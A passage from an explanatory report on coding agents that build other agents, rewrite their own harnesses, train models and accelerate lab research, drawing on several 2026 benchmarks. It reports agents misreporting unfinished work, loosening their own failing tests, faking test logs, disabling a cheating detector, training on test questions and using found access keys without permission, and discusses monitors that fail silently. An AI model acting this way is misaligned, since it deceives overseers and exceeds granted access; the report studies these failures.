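**False claims of completion.** GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of the bug-repair agent it built had produced the required reports on both example cases. But the delivered file differed from every version in the model's record of test runs, so the model had never run the final version.

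Across the creation and optimization tasks, builders claimed completion in 40 final reports, nine of which conflicted with the builders' own records. None of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial success or failure had such a conflict. A customer can therefore give more weight to an admission of failure than to a claim of success. Nine is a low estimate of how often builders were wrong about their agents, because it leaves out claims that were consistent with the builder's own tests but were false on the held-out cases.

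### What helps a builder

Wang and colleagues also changed the conditions one at a time on two creation tasks, translating PDFs and making slides from documents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built each agent three times under each condition.

| Change | PDF translation | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| From no visible cases to two | 0.0 → 34.3 | 4.2 → 33.5 |
| From two visible cases to four | 34.3 → 33.2 | 33.5 → 15.2 |
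| Adding a prescribed design | 39.2 → 40.4 | 29.6 → 7.4 |
| Adding an instruction to write and run its own tests | 39.2 → 48.9 | 29.6 → 31.2 |

The baselines differ because the top two rows use four held-out cases and the others use six. Giving the builder two examples instead of none helped greatly, probably because they show what a finished job looks like. Adding two more didn't help. Telling the builder how to design the agent made the slides much worse. Telling it to test its own work improved PDF translation, though that gain could be chance, and made the slide results more consistent.

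More running time didn't solve the problem either. The testers rebuilt all ten creation tasks with 25 minutes per case instead of 10. No agent used the full time, and a third of the held-out runs still produced no valid result. The average score was 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the held-out ones.

Changing the builder's harness could affect scores a lot, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on PDF translation in Codex and 42.8 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. On desktop automation, it scored 3.2 in Codex and zero in OpenCode.

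Results also depend partly on luck. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same new feature for a tutoring agent three times under identical conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A customer could order several builds and use private test cases to choose the best one. But the customer would have to write those cases and hold some back to check the winner, because picking the highest score also favors builds that got lucky on the cases used to choose.

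### Agents for customer service

AgentSWE doesn't compare its builders with human engineers, so low scores may partly reflect very demanding tasks. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. It has coding agents build customer service agents for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank. The builder gets the kinds of records a business keeps, such as handbooks, call transcripts and spreadsheets. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client who knows undocumented rules. Simulated customers then talk to the finished agent, which must stay within a budget for running costs.

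The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these tests. Agents an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%. The expert had helped write the benchmark and knew the correct rules, so an ordinary engineer's agents would probably score lower, but the result shows that most of the tests can be passed.

The average also hides a large difference between businesses. Opus 5's agents passed 59% of tests for the airline, retailer and telecom company, but only 5.9% for the bank, which accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks. The bank's rules contain 2,969 separate facts, while each of the other businesses has between 85 and 155. In the task that covered all the bank's rules, builders searched about 1,700 files by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of them. This approach often works for finding a function in a codebase but works badly for finding a rule that someone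 mentioned once in a phone call.

Builders also rarely asked the client questions, which made up 0.3% of their actions. Agents whose builders asked nothing averaged 16%, and those whose builders asked at least four questions averaged 50%. The builders that asked may have differed in other ways, so questions may not explain the whole difference. In at least one case, a builder searched three times for a memo about a funding minimum and then declared the gap "inherent to the task". If it had asked, the client would have told it that the minimum was $2,500.

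Building an agent took little time or money. Opus 5 took 3.6 hours and $42 on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 48 minutes and $18 and scored almost as high, at 22.0%. In twelve runs, the builders treated their work as finished and stopped with at least half of their eight hours unused.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test with older models, also found a gap between agents and people. It gave coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, 12 or 24 hours to write agents for mathematics, science questions and programming, with repeated feedback from practice problems. The agents they built rarely matched those designed by people, and results varied widely between runs.

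### Improving a harness and writing one from scratch

A builder has an easier starting point when a working agent already exists. In *AIE-Bench*, which Mishra and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop, a "meta-agent" proposes changes to a "target agent" to make it better at using a command line or calling tools. The benchmark strictly limits what the meta-agent may change and how many attempts it gets. It also covers agents that rewrite their own harness. AIE-Bench is closest to AgentSWE's optimization tasks, since the builder has a score to raise and doesn't have to work out what a customer wants.

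A builder in this position can also borrow ideas. The prompts in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a project on improving coding harnesses automatically, include instructions to search the web for techniques used by top-ranked agents and for techniques that failed.

The best result so far is for a harness written from scratch. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents six hours to write a coding harness using only Python's standard library. It then tested each harness with three different models on five tasks: writing three fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and fixing two bugs. Claude Opus 5.5's harness scored 0.468, while Claude Code scored 0.438 on the same tasks with the same three models.

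This result amounts to a tie, because each bug fix counts for one-fifteenth of the score (0.067) and Opus 5.5's harness would have lost with one fix fewer. Claude Code may have been at a disadvantage, because at least two of the three models it ran came from companies other than Anthropic. Still, Opus 5.5 built a match for one of the most widely used coding harnesses in a working day, for $85 in model fees.

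A harness built by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also almost matched Claude Code, scoring 0.421 for $3.46. Kimi K3 built that harness while working inside Claude Code. When it worked inside Codex instead, the harness it built scored only 0.256.

Newer models only partly explain why these results look so much better than AgentSWE's. GPT-6.1 Sol is also newer than anything in AgentSWE's main comparison, and its harness scored only 0.309. The task probably matters too. Models have seen many examples of coding harnesses, and a bug fix either works or doesn't. AgentSWE's customers want unusual combinations of features, and the builder has to find them all in a long written requirement.

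### Building with many agents in parallel

Many agents can work on a large project at once, as they did on Cursor's web browser, but that project had no single-agent version for comparison.

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues made such a comparison on a smaller project, building a server that runs a large language model on four GPUs. The score was the simulated income per GPU-hour. Neither of the two builders started any subagents when they were only allowed to use them. The testers then required at least five subagent tasks.

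| Builder | Income alone | Model fees alone | Income with subagents | Model fees with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.70 | $43 | $2.09 | $70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at its "high" effort setting | $7.31 | $56 | $10.32 | $102 |

GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 subagents but kept the GPUs for itself, so the subagents couldn't test their work on the hardware. It gave them small pieces to improve, and the project became a collection of patches to a slow reference server. When it worked alone, it discarded that server within an hour and wrote a faster one. With subagents, it spent about 28% of its actions on coordination and completed 8 full tests, compared with 21 alone. The subagents also produced 81 files of notes, along with patches and features that never reached the finished server.

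Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave those working on speed their own GPUs. It earned more than it had alone, but the subagents may not explain the whole increase, because the solo run had stopped after 7.2 of the 12 hours. In another solo run, at a lower effort setting, Opus 5.5 worked for 9.4 hours and earned $11.07 for $91 in fees, earning more and spending less than in the run with subagents. Each figure comes from a single run, so the safest conclusion is that dividing the work badly can ruin a project that one agent could have done well.

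### Orchestration and monitoring tools

Agents also build the tools that run other AI systems. In another task from Singularity-Bench, the builder had four hours to write a scheduler that shares 16 GPUs among 28 models. The scheduler decides which models stay loaded and where each request goes. Opus 5.5's version scored 0.510, and a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 0.460. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.469, also beating NVIDIA's system, and used 21 cents in model fees.

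GPT-6.1 Sol's scheduler scored 0.392. It ran four of the largest models in turn in one slot, which spent most of its time loading them. These four models received between 11% and 27% of the traffic but answered no requests within the time limit. A manager who looked only at the average response could miss that some customers were getting no useful service.

Shi and colleagues found that 92% of the customer service agents that builders designed in their study used one model in a single loop, and none used a team of agents. In one experiment, they gave the builder a one-line hint to sort requests by type and review the agent's tool calls, and the score rose from 31% to 67%.

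Builders add simple safety tools more often. Among the agents built in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 71% had fixed rules that check a reply before the customer sees it, and 40% could switch to another model if the first one failed. Among those built in Claude Code with Opus 5, the shares were 57% and 55%.

These tools can fail too, and some failures are much easier to notice than others, as two coding harnesses in Singularity-Bench show. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's harness had a bug in how it handled incomplete tool requests. When the harness ran one model, the bug caused the model's provider to reject every later request, and two runs failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's harness had a check meant to stop the agent from finishing before the work was done, but when the harness ran another model, the check accepted three false claims of success.

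The two harnesses scored about equally badly with those models, at 0.094 and 0.072. In a real company, however, the rejected requests would produce error messages for an engineer to investigate, while the faulty check would mark the job as finished, and someone might put the broken code into use. The same check had caused no such trouble when GPT-6.1 Sol's harness ran a different model and scored 0.435. A company that changes the model inside an agent should therefore retest its checks.

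A monitoring tool that silently does nothing is worse than one that crashes, because people keep relying on it. After a crash, the company knows it has lost its protection and can pause the agent or check the work by hand. But a broken monitor that keeps running produces an empty list of alerts, which is also what a working monitor produces when there are no problems. People may also check less themselves because they believe the monitor is doing it. The same applies to the AI monitors that laboratories use to watch their own agents.

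How soon anyone notices depends on how often the monitor normally raises an alert. If a working monitor raises $\lambda$ alerts a day on average, and they arrive independently, the chance of no alerts for $n$ days is

$$P(\text{no alerts}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

If a working monitor averages two alerts a day, the chance of three silent days is only 0.25%, so an engineer should suspect a fault. If it averages one alert a month, that chance is about 90%, and the silence is almost no evidence of whether the monitor works. Monitors for rare, serious events can therefore stay broken the longest before anyone notices.

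Builders are bad at noticing failures in their own work that don't raise an error. In the study by Shi and colleagues, every builder noticed when the company's booking system timed out, but none noticed that the system returned search results in several pages and that their agents were reading only the first. Some builders also made failures harder to notice. In six runs, all in the Kimi Code harness, the builder loosened its own failing tests instead of fixing the agent. Another builder couldn't get bookings to work, so it wrote an imitation booking system in which they worked and tested the agent on that.

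An agent's own log can also be wrong about what the agent did. One of AgentSWE's editing tasks was to make OpenHands recover from interruptions without repeating or losing work. In one test, the modified agent reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but the testers' separate record showed that it had never applied the change on the local computer, and the file was still missing.

A company can catch this kind of failure by checking the result itself, as the testers did when they looked for the file. It can test a monitor by planting a fault from time to time and seeing whether an alert arrives. The builder shouldn't know what the planted faults look like, or it may write a monitor that detects only those.

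## Can coding agents improve themselves or train new models?

Coding agents can improve themselves and train new models on a small scale. One agent rewrote its own harness and went from solving 20% to 50% of a set of software bugs. Agents working alone have also trained small models that beat the developers' official versions at one narrow skill. But an agent with a new harness still runs on the same model, and the small models remain worse overall than the official ones.

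### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than coding agents. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change will help. Its goal is to maximize its utility, the total reward it can expect for the rest of its life:

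$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, including its code, and $Env$ is the state of its environment. The reward at time $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, $t$ is the present time, and $T$ is when the machine's life ends. $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might behave. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, code, environment and rewards. While one part of the program does ordinary work, another part searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. Once the search finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

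If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so it must prove that switching now beats waiting for something better. Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite that passes this test is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements will have no proof, and a real machine would also run out of time to find many proofs that do exist.

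Proving that a change will improve a coding agent is impractical because nobody can predict mathematically what a language model will do with a new tool. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment in which the agent changes its own code and the new version takes a coding test. This makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee of improvement, because the new version can pass the test by luck or by cheating.

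### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The system begins with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran the following steps 80 times.

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, each with its own harness code and test scores. At first the archive holds only the starting agent.
2. It chooses a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children. Even a bad agent has some chance.
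3. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

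The lenient rule in the last step was useful. The best agent came from a line whose score had dropped twice. In a version of the experiment without an archive, the system always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for unsolvable tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A human engineer might have made many of the changes. For instance, the agent learned to replace a short passage in a file without overwriting the rest, and to make several attempts at a bug and pick the best. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people at the time, though not the best commercial ones. One run took about two weeks.

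The improved agents also seem to have become better at improving themselves. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, scores rose at first but soon leveled off. The new harness also helped a model it was not developed on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the new one. But the starting agent was deliberately basic, which left many easy improvements to find.

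### Cheating on its own tests

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes two ways in which agents got credit for work they hadn't done. In the first, the agent was supposed to run a program's tests, but the model ran none and instead wrote text that looked like a test command and its output, with every test passing. The fake log became part of the prompt, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

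Zhang and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the prompt had become very long. It may have been an ordinary hallucination, a false statement the model produced without aiming to raise its score.

The developers then asked the system to fix the problem. They had the harness write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents earned up to 2 points for avoiding this. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating, through changes such as removing invented tool calls from the model's text. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not catch imitated tool calls, and the model could keep inventing test results.

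The agent had not seen the detector's code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden because cheating was more common when agents could read it. It is also unclear whether the agent meant to cheat. In a comment in its new code, it described the change as a switch to a "structured format" for the log. But the system rewards high scores regardless of how they were achieved, so a change that disables a detector can spread even if it was accidental.

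The developers caught the problem because the archive records every change and which agent made it, so they could read the two modifications. The problem would have been much harder to trace if the agent had changed the model's parameters.

### Learning from comparisons

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces many test logs but uses few of them for each change. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets agents learn from comparisons as well as from single failures. An agent can compare its own work on two tasks to find a weakness that appears in both. When it fails a task, it can also study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled that task and write a similar approach into its own code.

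Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this should help. Suppose that a failure makes the agent suspect a set of parts $C$ in its harness, while $M$ is the set of parts that are really faulty. If the agent picks a suspect at random, and repairs a faulty part with probability $s$ once it has picked it, the chance of a successful fix is

$$p_{\text{fix}} = s \cdot \frac{|C \cap M|}{|C|}$$

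If one of ten suspected parts is faulty and $s$ is 0.5, the chance is 5%. If a second failure with the same cause narrows the suspected parts to two, the chance rises to 25%. Comparing the failures doesn't help if they have different causes, or if the model can't work out from the logs what went wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin system. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley system guides its search by the results of whole family lines of agents, not just individual agents. Both systems used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 test attempts and 24 modifications. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 50.8% of tasks, the Huxley system's agent 77.9% and the Mendel system's agent 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, they solved 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%, respectively.

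The two systems differ by only three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, which could be luck. The Polyglot result is stronger evidence, because the new harness solved 93.3% of all 225 exercises, most of which were not used to develop it. The new harness also raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley system's harness lowered it to 13.3%.

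### Improvement without test scores

Testing every new agent is slow and encourages changes that help only on the test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore removes coding tasks from the self-improvement loop. In its system, ELITE, the agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one separately from the same starting version. The model then inspects the seven results, selects the ideas that fit together, and writes them into a single new agent. This process repeats for ten rounds. Automatic checks confirm that each new agent starts and can use its tools, but none attempts a coding task until the last round is over.

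Ren and colleagues compared three systems using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the time and cost of the Darwin and Huxley systems, which come from their original runs.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
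| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The final SWE-bench Pro scores for the Darwin and Huxley systems come from the same 60 tasks the systems used to guide their changes. Both gained more than 26 points on those tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey of self-evolving agents that reusing test cases this way can make adaptation to a test look like general progress. ELITE received no results from SWE-bench Pro, yet it improved almost as much on that benchmark and more on the other two sets.

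ELITE still depends on its basic checks. Without them, the final agent solved 59.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, slightly fewer than the starting agent. Test scores can also be useful for a narrow goal. In a single run, Ren and colleagues tested the seven versions in each round and kept the best one. This run reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but scored lower than ELITE on the other two sets.

The method also worked with a much stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 improved a small public harness called mini-swe-agent, raising its score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%. The harness also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

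### Why a fixed model limits the gain

All these systems change the harness and leave the model's parameters alone. A better harness can give the model more useful tools, more attempts and more relevant text, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. In Ren and colleagues' tests, ten rounds of self-improvement with ELITE raised Qwen-3.7-Plus's score on SWE-bench Pro from 33.3% to 45.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 60% with the original harness, so changing the model helped more than improving the harness.

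The model also writes the changes, so its ability limits how good they can be. And the easiest improvements may run out quickly. In one ELITE run with DeepSeek, the first accepted change raised the score from 60% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. The slowdown may be partly because a score above 80% leaves less room to improve, but the run shows no sign of gains that build on each other.

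People also set the rules that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parent agents and decide which agents to keep, and the system can't change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their procedure for making changes. That removes one limit, but a better procedure still needs a model that can write good changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually rewrite the code that trains its model, but they didn't try this because training is expensive.

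### Making training code faster

Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. This task is one small part of the work of training new models. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

A simple limit shows why this is not the speedup of a real training run. If the original code uses a fraction $u$ of what the hardware can do, the same calculations can run at most

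$$\text{maximum speedup} = \frac{1}{u}$$

times faster. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original code used less than 2% of the hardware's capacity, unless Claude also found a way to do fewer calculations. A company that spends heavily on training has good reason to remove such waste already. If its code used 40% of the hardware's capacity, the most that anyone could gain in this way would be 2.5-fold.

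Anthropic therefore considers comparisons between models, and between Claude and a person, more informative than the multiple. Claude has become far better at this kind of optimization within a year. But faster code mainly produces the same model sooner or allows more training for the same money, while a better training method could produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

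### Changing how a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests whether agents can find better training methods. In each of ten tasks, the agent receives a research project's code and must improve how that code trains or modifies a model. The agent has four hours on one GPU and can run a quick, approximate test as often as it likes. The testers then run the agent's code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and measure the resulting model with a test that the agent couldn't run.

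The tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert all results to one scale. A useless model scores 0, the project's original method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. For a result better than the original, the score is

$$\sigma = 0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{q - q_{\text{original}}}{q_{\text{perfect}} - q_{\text{original}}}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the new model. One task involves pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing some of its parameters. The measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text and is 1 for perfect prediction. The original method gave a perplexity of 53.4, and the best agents reached 13.0. On the logarithmic scale used for this task, that closes about 36% of the distance to perfection and scores 0.42.

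Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. In 124 attempts the result was worse than the original method's, though often only slightly. Of those 124 attempts, 19 produced no usable model.

The averages are low partly because the scale is very demanding. No model can predict every word of ordinary text with certainty, so human researchers couldn't reach a perplexity of 1 either. Chi and colleagues didn't test human researchers, so the scores don't show how far agents are from matching a good one.

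Of the 263 submissions with changes that could be classified, 141 only adjusted things like the length of training or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering the error that training tries to reduce. These scored higher, averaging 0.226 compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the difference may partly reflect their ability. Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

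Some of the best results came from redefining the problem. One task used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve puzzles. Several agents instead used a program to calculate the best moves and trained the model to copy them, and it solved every puzzle in the final test. This method works only where a program can already find the right answer. Without this task, the average score of the best single setup, Opus 5 at medium effort, would fall from 0.288 to 0.209.

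### Training a model without human help

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of agents that train models on their own. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent receives a small base model, a skill to improve, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It must find or create the training data, choose a method and write all the code.

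In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma model to write short programs. It downloaded about 200,000 examples and removed those that resembled the test questions. Its first training attempt hit a time limit after almost six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and then trained again with 30,000. Gemma's score on the test rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the GPU.

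The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows average scores for the four base models in the test.

| Skill | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
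| Writing short programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but much of this gain didn't require training. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the average to 18.1%, probably because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Opus 4.6's training did much better than the examples only on function calling.

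Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official versions at function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a version of Gemma that scored 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google's version also has to hold conversations, solve problems and behave safely, whereas the agent had to improve only one skill. On the other hand, the agent had only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training can use thousands.

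Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that somebody else had already trained. Some also found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. An AI judge checked for training on test questions and for substituted models, and runs it flagged received only the base model's score. Any cheating the judge missed would have raised the results.

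Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. The agent closed 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in March, although some of the difference may come from looking at only one base model. The remaining gap was largest in creative writing, where the agent's model scored 13.6% and the official one 49.2%.

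Researchers are also training models to get better at this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that creates post-training exercises for agents. Developers can then train a model on records of the agents' attempts, so the skill becomes part of the model's parameters.

Agents still struggle to produce good training data. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents had to write new exercises targeting a model's known weaknesses. The exercises covered the right weaknesses, but only about one submission in five had the right difficulty. Exercises that preserved the original difficulty were often too hard for every model, and the easiest way to avoid this was to restate the original problem. Giving the agents four times as long tripled their score. The benchmark evaluates only the exercises, so it doesn't show whether training on them would correct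 a model's weaknesses.

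## How much do agents speed up AI research inside the laboratories?

Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and help from AI is probably the main reason. METR made this estimate in November 2026 after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks, though it could publish only part of its evidence. The laboratories' own figures are often higher, because most of those figures measure something other than progress.

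| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Volume of code |
| Poll of 130 research staff, Anthropic | Median of 4 times, March 2026 | People's estimates of their own output |
| AI R&D that Claude "leads", Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Work that people mainly supervise |
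| Choice of the next research step, Anthropic | Model better in 64% of cases, April 2026 | Judgment at moments when a researcher went wrong |
| Agent running time, OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday, later 5.7 | Activity |
| Tasks finished without help, OpenAI | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Success on delegated tasks of two to four hours |
| Growth of benchmark scores, Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Progress on well-specified tasks |

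### Code and staff estimates

Code volume is the weakest of these measures. Anthropic's figure rose from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times in a single quarter. METR was inside the company for about half of that quarter and found nothing close to a fivefold increase in the pace of research.

Anthropic's staff poll comes closer to measuring the speedup. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The poll asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should leave out the extra scripts and clean-up jobs that people take on because agents make them easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds the overall claim plausible.

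Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the gain is fourfold, since a gain that large would radically change the author's forecast of when very capable AI will arrive. The essay suggests asking the employees who have thought hardest about how much AI helps them, and correcting for low-value work that people do only because they have AI.

There is good reason to distrust such estimates. Reviewing a different Anthropic staff survey in May, METR (2026) concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

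OpenAI asked its staff a question that may be harder to answer too generously. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company surveyed 101 people about how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of the team. If the smaller team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each remaining person must produce

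$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.7$$

times as much as before. This assumes that the colleagues would be gone for the same three months. It is a hypothetical trade, and a team might give up its least productive members first, which would make the implied gain smaller still. Even so, 1.7 is a long way from 4.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI R&D is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish this measure, along with figures on oversight and the use of computing power.

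The index sorts tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it completes most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude may find and fix the fault in a broken data pipeline, test the repair, then ask an engineer whether to deploy it.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time.

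By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of it, but none of the measured work reached AL5.

The ratings may be inflated, because the company asked its own model to grade that model's importance. However, a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so bias alone can't easily explain the rise. The threshold may partly explain why the rise was so sudden. A task counts toward the 26% only once Claude does most of it, and it then counts in full. If many tasks were just below that threshold, steady improvement in Claude could push a lot of them over it within a few months.

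The index also doesn't measure speed. An engineer who supervises Claude on a repair may finish in a tenth of the time, or hardly any sooner if the repair needs a lot of checking.

### Agent workdays and success rates at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, where an agent workday is eight hours of running time. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading this as research going three times faster, since the figure counts all running time, including time spent on dead ends, rather than discoveries or successful experiments.

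The company's November report put the average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of running time, equivalent to four agents working for more than 11 hours each. Most researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day.

OpenAI's success rates are better evidence of whether this activity is useful. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

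A simple example shows what the change could mean for a researcher. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. The average time per task is then

$$0.5 + (1 - q) \times 3 \text{ hours}$$

where $q$ is the agent's success rate. At 23%, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average and saves almost nothing. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still leave useful code behind and the researcher can do other work while the agent is running.

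OpenAI says the mix of tasks changed, so the rise in success rates doesn't come only from better agents. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. How much agents help depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

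In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October results show that such an intern is far from dependable, since it still needed help with, or failed at, about two-thirds of the delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

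At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but this level of use suggests that it considers the agents valuable. The company expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its measures of activity, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

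### Can agents choose the right research?

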